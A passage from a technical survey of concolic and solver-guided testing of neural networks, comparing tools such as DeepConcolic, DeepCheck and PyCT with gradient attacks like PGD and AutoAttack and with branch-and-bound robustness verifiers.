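The second step corresponds to the search strategy in a program tester, which selects the branch condition to negate. For neuron coverage, DeepConcolic selects the inactive neuron whose weighted sum is nearest to zero. Layers can differ in scale, so it first multiplies each sum by a constant for that layer. For example, if the sums go down to −10 in one layer and −100 in the next, a neuron at −2 in the second layer is treated as closer to activation than a neuron at −1 in the first.

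The third step uses the linear program from the section on activation patterns, which holds the earlier layers' on/off states fixed. If the program has no solution, some other combination of earlier states might still activate the neuron. *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (Berthier, Sun and colleagues, 2021), a guide by DeepConcolic's developers, describes a run in which the solver failed 100 times to activate one output neuron. The guide concludes that no input near the seed can activate it, but the failures only rule out inputs that leave the earlier layers' states unchanged.

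The oracle compares each test's label with that of the nearest known input and counts the test as adversarial if the labels differ. The loop doesn't use labels before this step. In the two-neuron network from the earlier sections, the loop would start from the seed (0.6, 0.3), add (0.65, 0.35), where h2 only just counts as on, and stop at 100% neuron coverage. Both tests are in class A, so it would miss the label flip 0.15 from the seed.

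Minimising the distance makes such a miss more likely, because the solver tends to stop where the neuron's output is still zero. The 2021 version of DeepConcolic draws a random minimum distance for each linear program, by default between 1/255 and about 0.1 of the brightness range, which forces the new input further from the old one.

### Pixel counts and Lipschitz constants

For the L0 distance, which a linear program can't handle, Sun and colleagues use the requirement as the objective of an existing global optimisation method. This was so slow for sign-sign coverage that they omitted those results. They still call the method symbolic analysis because it works with a set of test cases in a single run, but it doesn't solve a path constraint the way a concolic tester for programs does.

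They also used the loop to test how steeply a network's outputs can change. A function f has a Lipschitz constant c if, for every pair of inputs,

‖f(x1) − f(x2)‖ ≤ c · ‖x1 − x2‖.

The paper's version of this formula compares values in the input layer. This must be a mistake, because the ratio would then always be 1.

A small constant limits how close an adversarial input can be to the seed. In the two-neuron network, with distance measured by the larger coordinate change, the smallest constant that works for s is 4. At the seed, s is 0.4, so s can't reach zero within a distance of 0.4/4 = 0.1. The nearest flip is 0.15 away. But this argument holds only if it is proven that no pair of inputs exceeds the constant. A tester that searches for steep pairs can only show that a proposed constant is too small.

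Each Lipschitz coverage requirement specifies a constant c and a small region around an image. It is met when two inputs in that region have outputs that differ by more than c times the distance between the inputs. DeepConcolic starts at the centre of the region and moves one input to make its output as different as possible from the centre's. It uses compass search, which tries steps in different directions and needs no gradients. If the ratio of output difference to input distance is still too low, it fixes that input and uses the same search to move a second input away from it. It alternates between the two inputs until the ratio exceeds c or stops improving.

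Sun and colleagues tried constants from 0.01 to 20 on 50 MNIST images and 50 CIFAR-10 images. For the first MNIST image, a million random pairs reached a ratio of at most 3.23, and most stayed below 2. DeepConcolic reached 10.38, and it also did clearly better than random pairs across the other images.

Random pairs are a weak baseline, however, even for a function that just adds up 784 pixels. The steepest pair for that function raises every pixel by the same amount and has a ratio of 784. In a random pair, about as many pixels rise as fall and most of the changes cancel out, so the best of a million uniformly random pairs would have a ratio of only about 60. A gradient would give the steepest direction in one step. A large ratio also doesn't have to involve a label flip. In the two-neuron network, (0.8, 0.6) and (0.9, 0.7) have the maximum ratio of 4, and both are in class B.

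### High coverage and few label flips

In the main comparison, DeepConcolic and DeepXplore each started from one random image. With the L-infinity distance, DeepConcolic reached neuron coverage of 97.60% on MNIST and 84.98% on CIFAR-10. With L0, it reached 95.91% on MNIST and 98.63% on CIFAR-10. DeepXplore, which looks for disagreements between networks, reached between 77.56% and 83.25%, depending on the dataset and the kind of image change allowed.

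DeepXplore finished in seconds, though, while the experiments had a time limit of 12 hours. Pei and colleagues normally ran it on 2,000 seeds, and it could have processed many images in the time DeepConcolic needed for one. In this comparison, solving got more coverage out of a single image, but a tester with a whole dataset has little reason to start from only one image.

Sun and colleagues then counted the adversarial inputs in the finished suites. They accepted changes of up to 0.3 of the brightness range, or up to 100 pixels.

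| Criterion and distance | MNIST: adversarial share of suite | MNIST: smallest change | CIFAR-10: adversarial share of suite | CIFAR-10: smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, L-infinity | 13.93% | 0.0039 | 0.79% | 0.0039 |
| Sign-sign, L-infinity | 0.02% | 0.1215 | 0.36% | 0.0039 |
| Neuron boundary, L-infinity | 0.20% | 0.0806 | 7.71% | 0.0113 |
| Neuron coverage, L0 | 0.53% | 1 pixel | 5.59% | 1 pixel |
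| Neuron boundary, L0 | 0.09% | 1 pixel | 4.13% | 1 pixel |

High coverage did not reliably come with a high share of adversarial inputs. On MNIST, neuron coverage was almost the same with the L-infinity and L0 distances, but the adversarial share was 26 times as high with L-infinity. On CIFAR-10 with L-infinity, tests for neuron boundary coverage were almost ten times as likely to be adversarial as tests for neuron coverage, although Sun and colleagues describe the boundary coverage they reached as limited. They conclude that researchers should examine coverage criteria with several distance measures.

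The smallest changes are more impressive. Image files usually store brightness in 256 levels, so the smallest possible change to a pixel is 1/255, or about 0.0039, and the smallest possible L0 change is one pixel. DeepConcolic found changes at these limits that flipped the network's label, which shows that some images lie very close to a class boundary. This doesn't show that a solver is needed to find such changes, because the paper has no gradient-attack baseline. A gradient attack limited to changes of 1/255 would have been a quick and obvious comparison. The paper also reports the share of adversarial inputs without suite sizes or running times, so the number found per hour is unknown.

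At the other end of the range, 100 pixels is an eighth of an MNIST image, and a change that large can alter what the image shows. Some of DeepConcolic's L-infinity examples gradually swap black and white. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021) reports coverage separately for tests it classes as valid and those it classes as invalid. For three classifiers of SVHN house numbers, it lists DeepConcolic's coverage only in the invalid group.

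The coverage score can also be misleading. Berthier and colleagues tested a network that recognises activities such as walking and sitting from a phone's motion sensors. A single random input scored 99.4% neuron coverage, and three more brought the score to 100% without a label flip. These high scores were largely an artefact, because the tool read the neurons' values after the ReLU, where nothing is negative, and so counted every hidden neuron as on. The network did have adversarial inputs, as a different set of 1,768 DeepConcolic tests for it contained 54 of them.

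### A solver call for every test

DeepConcolic is a concolic tester but not a hybrid one, because it lacks the random phase that starts Majumdar and Sen's method. It runs the network to measure how close its existing tests are to each requirement, then generates each new test by solving a linear program or another optimisation problem. The software later gained a fuzzer, but only as a separate mode. Berthier and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they ultimately wanted to interleave the fuzzer with the symbolic engine but had not yet done so.

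Alternating between guessing and solving would make sense under Kong and colleagues' rule, which favours guessing until a solver call becomes the quicker way to reach something new. Many neurons switch on for some ordinary image, and running the network on an image takes very little time. DeepConcolic makes some use of this for sign-sign and boundary coverage, where Sun and colleagues began with 1,000 sampled images instead of one. Even then, they tested only some of the neurons.

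Sample runs in the tutorial give an idea of how long solving takes. The network classifies Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey images of clothing, and its first layer has 21,632 neurons. Solving ten linear programs for that layer took just under 15 minutes with a free solver. This raised the layer's neuron coverage by 75 neurons, from 37.49% to 37.84%, and produced no adversarial inputs. At that rate, covering the remaining 13,447 neurons would take about 45 hours. Berthier and colleagues left out the deeper layers because the linear programs grow with depth, though they note that commercial solvers are faster.

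For the same network, the L0 search ran 100 iterations in under a minute. It mostly changed the brightness of single pixels. Coverage over three layers rose from 36.5% to 56.9%, and four of the 92 tests were adversarial. Sign-sign coverage was much harder to achieve. Its linear programs typically had more than 100,000 constraints, and ten attempts with a commercial solver produced three tests, none adversarial, which reached 0.003% coverage. These are short demonstrations on one network, so the adversarial counts mean little, but the differences in speed are large.

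Guo and colleagues argue that concolic testing is limited because it aims to cover individual neurons, which they consider a shallow description of what a network does. Faster solving would not fix this. DeepConcolic's developers tried to go further by compressing each layer's outputs into a few "hidden features" and seeking tests that move these features into unfamiliar ranges. In the tutorial, linear programming produced five tests in ten attempts but left the score at 86.7%, because the method approximates the features and the new inputs missed their targets. The L0 search did better, with four tests, a score of 95.6% and one adversarial input.

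### Pairs of neurons and a gradient fallback

Sun and colleagues introduced sign-sign coverage in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, where they applied the same kind of linear program to ten small MNIST networks. Each program had about 3,300 to 3,900 constraints, and a laptop solved it in less than a second. Sign-sign coverage ranged from 86.7% to 100%, and 5.8% to 18.9% of the test pairs were adversarial.

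The lowest of these shares is 290 times the 0.02% that DeepConcolic found on MNIST with the same criterion. The networks were different, DeepConcolic tested only a subset of neurons, and the two papers may not count tests in the same way. The share of adversarial inputs therefore depends as much on the set-up as on the network. Sun and colleagues nevertheless suggest that high coverage combined with a low adversarial share indicates a robust network. On the first of their ten networks, the share was 18.9% for sign-sign coverage but 6.7% and 21.1% for two related criteria, all with coverage above 99%, so a developer's judgement of the network's robustness would depend on the criterion they chose.

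Linear programs become impractical for networks with millions of neurons, so Sun and colleagues also wrote a gradient search. It takes an image x1 and creates a second input x2 with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a one-step gradient attack that changes every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that increases the network's error. If x1 and x2 meet the requirement, the search stops. If neurons have changed sign when they should not have, the search moves x2 back towards x1. Otherwise it moves x2 further away, adjusting its step size as it goes.

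They used this search on VGG16, an ImageNet classifier, with groups of neurons in place of single ones. For 2,000 random pairs of groups, between 10.5% and 14.6% of the tests were adversarial, depending on group size. The changes typically affected about half the pixels in an image, each by a very small amount. The search begins with a gradient attack, which may have produced many of the adversarial inputs by itself. Running FGSM on the same images without any coverage requirement would have shown how many, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

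### Putting the label in the constraints

In DeepCheck, also from 2018, Gopinath and colleagues use the solver to look for an input that has the seed's activation pattern but a different label, rather than to raise coverage. Such an input adds no coverage, so testers that reward new activations aren't guided toward it.

DeepCheck and DeepConcolic both miss the label flip at 0.15 in the two-neuron network. DeepCheck misses it because it searches only inputs that share the seed's activation pattern, and DeepConcolic because its search never requires the label to change.

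To choose the one or two pixels to change, DeepCheck first runs the image through its translated program and works out the linear formula for the predicted class's score, in which each pixel's coefficient is the gradient of the score with respect to that pixel. It ranks the pixels by their coefficient multiplied by their value. It then goes down the ranking, treating one pixel at a time as unknown, and passes the constraints to the SMT solver Z3.

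Gopinath and colleagues tested ten MNIST images, one of each digit, on a small network with 92% accuracy. Every image had at least one pixel that could flip the label without changing the pattern. Of the 126 such pixels, 108 were in the images of 0, 5 and 7. Checking pixels in order from the top left corner took 71 to 516 attempts to find the first flip, while following the ranking took 1 to 21.

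For single pixels, the solver hardly seems necessary. An MNIST image has 784 pixels with 256 brightness levels each, so trying every one-pixel change takes about 200,000 runs, which is little work for a network this small. This exhaustive search would also find the flips that change the activation pattern. The solver is more useful for pairs of pixels, where exhaustive search would take about 20 billion runs per image. DeepCheck tried only pairs among the 39 highest-ranked pixels, or 741 pairs per image. Over the ten images, it found 819 pairs that flip the label even though neither pixel can do so alone.

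*Symbolic Execution for Importance Analysis and Adversarial Generation in Neural Networks*, a later version of the work by Gopinath, Zhang and colleagues, compares DeepCheck with FGSM on one image of a 3. FGSM changed almost every pixel of the digit, while DeepCheck changed one. But FGSM is designed to spread small changes over the whole image, and DeepCheck may give its one pixel any brightness, so the two methods had different perturbation budgets. Gopinath and colleagues also say that when the solver finds no solution, this proves the network robust to changes in the chosen pixels. The proof covers only changes that keep the seed's activation pattern.

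The later version also applies DeepCheck to text, using a network that classifies 30-word extracts from film reviews as positive or negative. The network represents each word by 30 numbers. DeepCheck treats the numbers for the most important words as unknowns, solves for values that flip the verdict, and replaces each solution with the nearest real word. This replacement sometimes undoes the flip. In one successful case, changing "irritating" to "stupid" and "this" to "mode" turned a negative verdict positive. Choosing words by importance required fewer replacements than choosing at random for seven of the eleven extracts shown, but one still needed 17 of its 30 words replaced. Some of the same researchers later made the translation step into a separate tool, *NeuroSPF* (Usman, Noller and colleagues, 2021), which converts a trained network into Java code that Symbolic PathFinder, an existing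 symbolic execution tool, can analyse.

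## Can solver-guided testing handle Transformers and larger networks?

The softmax in Transformers' attention layers doesn't fit the linear constraints that DeepConcolic and DeepCheck solve. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Influence-Guided Concolic Testing of Transformer Robustness*, built a concolic tester for small Transformers. In a 2026 revision, they also applied it to two convolutional networks with more than 11 million parameters. The tester flipped the label of many images by changing a single number, but it's less clear that it needed a solver to find those flips.

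### Numbers that carry formulas

The tester extends PyCT, a concolic tester for ordinary Python programs. PyCT replaces chosen input numbers with pairs that hold an actual value and a formula. If a chosen input v is currently 2, its pair is (2, v). Adding 1 gives (3, v + 1), and doubling that gives (6, 2v + 2). PyCT then runs the usual concolic loop, in which it queues the branches that a run didn't take, solves for inputs that reach them one branch at a time, and stops when a classifier's label changes.

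PyCT can't follow formulas through the compiled code that normally multiplies a network's matrices. For *Constraint-based Adversarial Example Synthesis* (2024), Yu, Chi and Chen therefore rewrote the layers as plain Python loops. They covered convolutional networks and two kinds of recurrent network, which read a sequence step by step and carry some numbers from each step to the next.

Recurrent networks often use tanh, which gives PyCT no branch to negate, so Yu and colleagues added branches to it. Their tanh function checks whether its argument is 0, at least 3 or at most −3, but computes the same formula in every case. In their example the argument is 1.028 + 0.1x, and x starts at −0.8. Solving for an argument of 0 gives x = −10.28. Changing x to that value lowers the predicted class's probability from 0.681 to 0.552, which isn't enough to change the label. The added branches give the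 solver conditions to solve for, but the network's formula is the same on both sides of each branch, whereas it changes where a ReLU switches.

### Attention as a series of comparisons

An attention layer reads a sequence of tokens, each of which is a short list of numbers. For every token it computes three new lists, called the query, the key and the value. The score between tokens t and u is

S(t,u) = (query of t · key of u) / √d,

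where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products, and d is the length of a key. Softmax turns each row of scores into weights, which the layer uses to average the values of all the tokens.

Exponentials of large scores can overflow, so software usually subtracts the row's largest score, m, first:

weight(t,u) = exp(S(t,u) − m) / Σ exp(S(t,w) − m), summed over all tokens w.

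A loop finds m, the largest score, by comparing each score with the largest one so far. In plain Python each comparison is an `if` statement, and these comparisons create most of the branches that PyCT can negate in the attention layers. Hong and colleagues concretise the exponentials, so each attention weight becomes a fixed number from the current run.

Taking the other side of such a comparison usually means that a token gives its largest weight to a different token. But subtracting the same number from every score in a row doesn't change the weights, so the network computes the same smooth function whichever score is largest. These branches are therefore more like the ones added to tanh than like a ReLU's, and they are useful only if a shift in attention often comes with a change of label.

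The paper's toy example has two tokens of one number each, 2 and 1, and the network assigns them to class 9. The first number is free. Leaving out the common factor of 1/√2, the scores are:

| | Key of token 1 | Key of token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Query of token 1 | 3v² + 6v + 3 | 6v + 6 |
| Query of token 2 | 6v + 6 | 12 |

At v = 2, the first row is 27 and 18, and the second is 18 and 12. The first score is the larger in both rows, so PyCT queues the two opposite outcomes:

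- 6v + 6 > 3v² + 6v + 3, which holds when v is between −1 and 1
- 12 > 6v + 6, which holds when v is below 1

Suppose PyCT picks the second. Any value below 1 would work, and the solver returns v = −3. PyCT runs the network on −3 and 1, and the class changes from 9 to 8. In the first run, token 2 gave 98.6% of its attention weight to token 1. Its scores are now −12 and 12, so it gives almost all of its attention weight to itself.

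The same example shows the drawback of concretisation. *Concolic Testing on Inference Decision Logic of Neural Network Models*, an earlier draft of the work by Hong, Yu and colleagues, gives 2.958v + 4.042 as the formula PyCT records for token 2's output in the first run. It treats the weights 0.986 and 0.014 as constants. At v = −3 the formula gives about −4.8, but the layer's real output is 7. If PyCT used the formula to solve for a branch in a later layer, the solution could easily miss that branch, much as outdated values could send DART down an unplanned path.

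PyCT therefore runs the original network on every solution before it reports a flip. The reported flips are real, but the search can miss others. Concretisation also keeps the formulas simple. Queries and keys are linear in v, so the attention scores, which are their products, are quadratic. Because the attention weights are constants, the layer's output is linear in v again, and the scores in the next attention layer are still quadratic.

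### Choosing which branch to solve

The one-layer Transformer in the main experiment treats each of an image's 1,024 pixels as a token. Changing one pixel changes a whole row and a whole column of the score matrix. This gives at least about 2,000 comparisons that depend on v for each attention head (a separate set of queries, keys and values). PyCT can't solve them all in a few minutes, so the order in which it tries them matters.

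Hong and colleagues rank the pending branches by

(1 − α) · log₁₀(|s| + 10⁻¹²) − α · log₁₀(L + 1),

and solve the highest-ranked one first. L is the length of the path to the branch. The influence s is a SHAP value, an estimate of how much a neuron contributes to the network's output compared with its usual contribution on a set of background images. The setting α runs from 0, which ranks by influence alone, to 1, which ranks by path length alone. For example, a branch with s = 0.01 and L = 99 scores −2.0 at α = 0.6. One with ten times the influence but L = 999 scores −2.2, so PyCT solves the shorter path first. At α = 0.4 the order is reversed.

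Exact SHAP values are awkward to compute inside networks with connections that skip layers, such as ResNet18. For these networks, PyCT instead multiplies the gradient of the predicted class's score by the difference between a neuron's output and its average output on the background images. So the search already uses gradients, but only to decide what to solve first.

### Results on five networks

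The main experiment used the first 100 test images of CIFAR-10 on each of five networks. PyCT could change only one colour channel of one pixel, which it chose by SHAP value, and had 900 seconds per image. Hong and colleagues compared it with differential evolution, a search that combines candidate changes into new ones and keeps those that work better, using only the network's outputs.

| Network | Parameters | Flips by PyCT | Flips by differential evolution | PyCT only | Differential evolution only |
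|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 1 layer | 395,609 | 46 | 4 | 45 | 3 |
| Transformer, 2 layers | 396,769 | 54 | 8 | 47 | 1 |
| Transformer, 8 blocks | 108,262 | 40 | 9 | 35 | 4 |
| ResNet18 | 11,183,562 | 85 | 21 | 65 | 1 |
| VGG16 | 14,995,146 | 75 | 33 | 44 | 2 |

PyCT flipped the label in 300 of the 500 cases, compared with 75 for differential evolution. It did better on all five networks and had its highest success rates on the two largest.

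These are label flips, and an unknown share of them are not adversarial inputs. Hong and colleagues didn't remove images that the networks already misclassified, so some flips may have corrected a wrong label. A network's confidence is also often lower on images it misclassifies, which would make their labels easier to flip.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to differential evolution. Its success rate levelled off before the 900 seconds were up, and Hong and colleagues suggest that it had used up its allowed queries or stopped making progress. Restarting it might have found more flips. PyCT's recorded times also exclude the time spent computing the SHAP values.

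More importantly, PyCT has access to the network's weights, which differential evolution lacks. The experiment doesn't include a gradient attack on one coordinate, which would have been a fairer comparison.

### What produced the flips?

Hong and colleagues tested the ranking on the two-layer Transformer, with 1,800 seconds per image. The first row below is for a plain queue, which solves branches in the order PyCT found them.

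| Order of solving | Flips in 100 images | Median time (s) | Median path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain queue | 56 | 468 | 746 |
| α = 0 (influence alone) | 40 | 1,800 | 1,029 |
| α = 0.2 | 53 | 463 | 804 |
| α = 0.4 | 58 | 232 | 456 |
| α = 0.6 | 60 | 230 | 285 |
| α = 0.8 | 60 | 268 | 256 |
| α = 1 (path length alone) | 60 | 239 | 258 |

Nearly all of the gain from α = 0.6 over the plain queue on this network seems to come from solving short paths first, although the paper presents it as the benefit of SHAP guidance. The α = 0.6 setting halves the median time and adds four flips, but ranking by path length alone finds just as many flips and takes only nine seconds longer at the median. Ranking by influence alone does worse than the plain queue, because the most influential branches can lie at the end of long paths that are slow to solve. Hong and colleagues also chose α = 0.6 from this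 table and then used it in the main comparison on the same 100 images. They acknowledge that the results partly reflect tuning, although the neighbouring settings do almost as well.

The earlier draft has mixed results for SHAP ordering. On a one-layer Transformer trained on Fashion-MNIST, SHAP ordering flipped 67 images and a plain queue flipped 65. On a two-layer Transformer, two versions of SHAP ordering flipped eight and seven images, while the queue flipped 11. On a tiny convolutional network for MNIST, where PyCT could change up to eight pixels, SHAP ordering flipped 39 images and the queue flipped 15. DeepConcolic flipped 94 images on the same network when it minimised the number of changed pixels, but it altered them heavily. With the L-infinity distance, it flipped one.

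To check whether the choice of pixel explained PyCT's success, Hong and colleagues put random values into the pixel that SHAP had selected. Only 1 to 5% of 100 such tests flipped the label, so the choice of pixel alone isn't enough. But this is a weak test of whether the solver is needed. If each image got one random value, the test compares a single guess with a search of up to half an hour.

A better control would be to try every value, as a tester could for DeepCheck's single pixels. Trying all 256 levels of the chosen coordinate takes 256 runs of the network, which should take seconds. Doing the same for all 3,072 coordinates takes 786,432 runs. A graphics card could probably finish those within the 900 seconds, even for ResNet18, and the search would find every single-coordinate flip that an image file can store. The solver isn't limited to those levels, so some of its solutions might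 stop working once someone saves the image. With one free coordinate, the experiment shows that PyCT can run on these networks, but it tests the solver on a problem small enough to search exhaustively.

### Testing pairs of people

*Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (Huang, Hong and Yu, 2025) used PyCT to look for unequal treatment. For example, if a network decides whether to approve loans, and changing only an applicant's race, age or sex changes the decision, the two versions of the application are evidence of unequal treatment. The oracle only compares the two decisions, so it doesn't need a correct label or a perturbation budget.

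In the first experiment, PyCT started from up to 1,500 records per network and could change one protected attribute, such as age. In 23 of 25 small networks, it found a pair of records that differed only in that attribute but received different predictions. Fairify, a verifier built for this problem, found one in 19 networks, with a limit of 1,800 seconds per network. PyCT had no such limit. It succeeded within 1,800 seconds on 20 networks and took longer on the other three, including ten hours on one. The two tools' times aren't strictly comparable because PyCT ran 30 processes in parallel.

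On four of the networks, changing the age at random in a large sample of records never changed the decision, but PyCT found a pair of records that differed only in age and got different decisions. A solver should be most useful for finding failures this rare. As with the single colour value, though, a tester could try every age. If the data record sex as one of two values, one extra run per person is enough to check whether changing it changes the decision.

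The solver has a better use in PyFair, an extension that doesn't start from a fixed set of people. PyFair joins two copies of the network into one. The inputs are p and p′, the protected attributes of the two versions, and n, everything else about the person, which both copies share. If W_P and W_N are the first layer's weights for the protected attributes and for the rest, the joined first layer computes

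- W_P·p + W_N·n + b for the first copy
- W_P·p′ + W_N·n + b for the second.

The later layers run side by side without affecting each other, and the joined network outputs 1 if the two decisions differ. PyCT then searches for values of p, p′ and n that give a 1. Because n can also vary, the solver can construct a person who isn't in the data. If PyCT explores every path without finding a 1, it has proved that no such values exist, as long as its formulas describe the network exactly.

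When PyFair could change two or three protected attributes at once, it found a pair in 15 of 17 joined networks. It also found a pair in each of three networks retrained with other researchers' methods to reduce bias. Retraining had lowered the share of sampled records with unequal treatment from 9.33% to between 1.00% and 2.61%. These searches took four to seven hours each.

Proving a network fair was much harder. Huang and colleagues made five networks fair by setting all the weights on the protected attribute to zero. This guaranteed that the attribute had no effect, but PyFair still had to rule out the paths one by one. It finished two of the five within the 1,800-second limit, one of them with two seconds left. Those two had 20 and 22 branches left to explore after the first run, while the three unfinished ones had between 102 and 248.

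### What limits the size of the network

PyCT did best on the two largest networks, so the number of parameters is a poor guide to whether it can handle a network. The number of free inputs matters more. Yu and colleagues tested a recurrent network with 53,301 parameters that classifies film reviews and reads each review as 16,000 numbers. With ten free inputs, PyCT completed only 18 runs of the network in tests that lasted up to 12 hours each. With 100 or 1,000, every step had to update formulas with so many unknowns that PyCT didn't complete a run within 12 hours on any of seven reviews, and so never checked a label.

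Path constraints also grow. Each queued branch includes all the conditions before it, so 2,000 comparisons in a row produce 2,000 constraints averaging about 1,000 conditions each, or about two million conditions in total. In the earlier draft, constraints from the last layers often exceeded a gigabyte, although the larger of its two Transformers had only 103,795 parameters. Letting the solver change a second pixel raised the average number of constraints in unsuccessful searches on the smaller Transformer from 1,192 to 2,105.

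A tester can limit this growth by freeing fewer inputs, skipping long paths or concretising more of the computation. Each makes the search faster but leaves out possible flips. With one free coordinate, PyCT does not test the small changes across a whole image that a typical gradient attack makes.

The networks tested so far are also much smaller than typical Transformers. ViT-Base, a standard vision Transformer, has about 86 million parameters, more than 200 times as many as the largest Transformer that Hong and colleagues tested. They leave larger vision Transformers to future work.

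Concolic testing avoids these limits when it tests the library code that runs a network, because that code has ordinary branches whose number doesn't depend on the network's size. *Lightweight Concolic Testing via Path-Condition Synthesis for Deep Learning Libraries* describes PathFinder, which found 61 crash bugs in these libraries. Developers confirmed that 59 were previously unknown.

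## Does adding a solver find inputs that gradient attacks miss?

The DeepConcolic and PyCT evaluations did not include a strong gradient attack on the same images, so their results can't show that a solver finds inputs such an attack would miss. Better evidence comes from verifiers, many of which run a gradient attack first and use constraint solving only if it fails.

### How PGD searches

The usual gradient attack is PGD (projected gradient descent), which changes an image in many small steps. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) gives the update as

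xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇J(xₜ, y))).

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, y is the correct label, and J is the network's error on that label. The gradient ∇J gives the rate at which the error rises as each pixel gets brighter. PGD uses only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel by α in the direction that increases the error. The projection Π then returns any pixel outside the perturbation budget to the nearest allowed value. If a pixel starts at 100 and may change by 8, a step of 2 from 107 gives 109, and Π sets it back to 108. FGSM takes one large step instead.

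Each PGD step takes about as long as a few ordinary runs of the network, even for a colour image with thousands of values, because one forward and one backward pass give the slopes for all the pixels at once.

The slopes describe only the current point, though, and PGD can follow them to a point where it gets stuck. Suppose PGD attacks the two-neuron network from the earlier sections, starting at the seed (0.6, 0.3) with a budget of 0.16 and steps of 0.04. To flip the label, it has to push s below zero. At the seed, s = x1 − x2 + 0.1, so each step lowers x1 and raises x2. After four steps PGD reaches (0.44, 0.46), where both ReLUs are off and s is 0.1. Small changes there don't affect s, so every slope is zero and PGD stops. The label does flip at (0.76, 0.46), but reaching that point requires raising x1, and the slopes at the seed led PGD to lower it.

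Attackers deal with this by starting PGD from several random points within the budget. If both ReLUs are on at the starting point, PGD raises both inputs and reaches the flip. This is true of about 24% of starting points, and PGD fails from all the others, so ten random starts all miss the flip about 7% of the time. Random guessing is still far worse, since only one random input in 384 is itself a flip.

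Gradients can also vanish because the standard error measure, cross-entropy, depends on the softmax probabilities. If the correct class leads by 120 points before softmax, the other classes have probabilities of about 10⁻⁵², which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The computed gradients are then zero too, even if a small change to the input would change the classification.

Some flips are hard to find because they occupy so little of the budget. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen inputs while resisting PGD everywhere else. Of the 260 planted inputs, 206 went undetected by both PGD, with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each, and a stronger collection of attacks. In the two networks where they measured it, the average distance from a planted input to a correctly classified point was 0.00026 and 0.00073, compared with budgets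 of 0.5 and 0.2 respectively.

### A stronger baseline

That collection was AutoAttack, introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020). It runs four attacks with fixed settings, so a developer can't make a network look robust by choosing a poor step size. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step sizes. One increases cross-entropy, and the other uses a ratio of score differences, which stays the same if all the scores are multiplied by the same factor. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that crosses a class boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, changes random square patches and uses no gradients.

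The variety matters because each attack can fail badly on some networks. Even attacks with similar success rates may succeed on different images, so Croce and Hein count an image as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. RobustBench, a public ranking of more than 120 defended networks, lists accuracy under AutoAttack (*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, 2022). A solver-based tester should be compared with at least AutoAttack, and preferably also PGD from hundreds of random starts.

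### Branch and bound

Many verifiers begin with an attack because a single input that flips the label is enough to disprove robustness. The verifier in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022), for example, runs a variant of FGSM repeatedly with different settings. If no attack succeeds, the verifier tries to prove that no such input exists.

DeepConcolic's linear program describes one activation pattern. A verifier needs to describe them all, which it can do by adding a yes-or-no variable for each ReLU. Let u and v again be a neuron's values before and after the ReLU, and suppose that u stays between l and r for every input within the budget, with l below zero and r above. The constraints are:

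- v ≥ 0 and v ≥ u
- v ≤ r·a
- v ≤ u − l·(1 − a)
- a is 0 or 1.

Setting a to 0 turns the ReLU off by forcing v to be 0, and setting a to 1 turns it on by forcing v to equal u. The resulting problem is a mixed-integer program. A general-purpose solver can in principle find the input with the lowest s, but it may need hours even for a small network because each extra ReLU can double the number of cases.

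*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that avoids solving most of these cases separately. The verifier first lets each undecided variable a take any value between 0 and 1. This relaxed problem is much easier, but it allows some combinations of neuron values that the network can't produce. Its lowest s is therefore a lower bound on the real s. If the bound is positive, the label can't flip. Otherwise, the verifier picks an undecided ReLU, splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case, and bounds each one.

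For the two-neuron network with a budget of 0.16, this takes one split:

1. Within the budget, the weighted sum for h1 lies between −0.02 and 0.62, and the one for h2 between −0.42 and 0.22. Either ReLU could be on or off.
2. The relaxed problem gives a lower bound of −0.134, at the point (0.46, 0.46). The network's real output there is 0.1, so this point is not a flip, but the negative bound leaves open the possibility of one elsewhere.
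3. The verifier splits on h2. With h2 off, s is at least 0.1, so the verifier discards that case.
4. With h2 on, the bound is −0.04, at (0.76, 0.46). The network's real output there is also −0.04, which makes it a flip.

With a budget of 0.14, the same split gives bounds of 0.12 and 0.04. Both are positive, which proves that no flip exists. In a larger network with 300 undecided ReLUs, a case that fixes ten of them can contain up to 2²⁹⁰ activation patterns, and a single positive bound rules out all of them.

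The verifier in De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, also runs the network on the point behind each bound, as in steps 2 and 4. This takes little time and sometimes finds an adversarial input during an attempted proof.

Computing bounds takes most of the running time in branch and bound. Linear programming gives tight bounds but is slow. Bound propagation carries simple linear limits from layer to layer, which graphics cards do quickly, but early versions couldn't make full use of the on-off decisions. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) solved this problem, and its method is now part of the verifier α,β-CROWN. Branch and bound also works for any activation function with suitable bounds, including sigmoid and tanh, which have no on-off pattern for a concolic tester to record.

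### Compared with a fuzzer that calls a solver

An attack-first verifier resembles a hybrid fuzzer such as Driller in its order of work, but uses its solver differently.

| Step | Hybrid fuzzer | Attack-first verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap search | Mutates seeds and keeps those that take new branches | Runs PGD or a similar attack, often from several starting points |
| When to switch | New coverage stalls | The attack ends without a flip |
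| What it solves | One path constraint with a condition negated | The whole budget, then cases with some ReLUs fixed |
| Use of a solution | The fuzzer mutates it further | The network runs it to check for a flip |
| If there is no solution | Tries another branch | Discards the case as safe |
| How the search ends | Usually when time runs out | With a flip, a proof or a timeout |

The verifier uses bounds on how far s might fall in each case, rather than coverage, to decide which group of patterns to examine first. DeepConcolic chooses the inactive neuron that is easiest to switch on, even if switching it on has no effect on the label.

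But a verifier that runs its attack once and then starts the proof lacks the exchange of inputs that made Driller effective. It doesn't use the inputs on which PGD almost succeeded.

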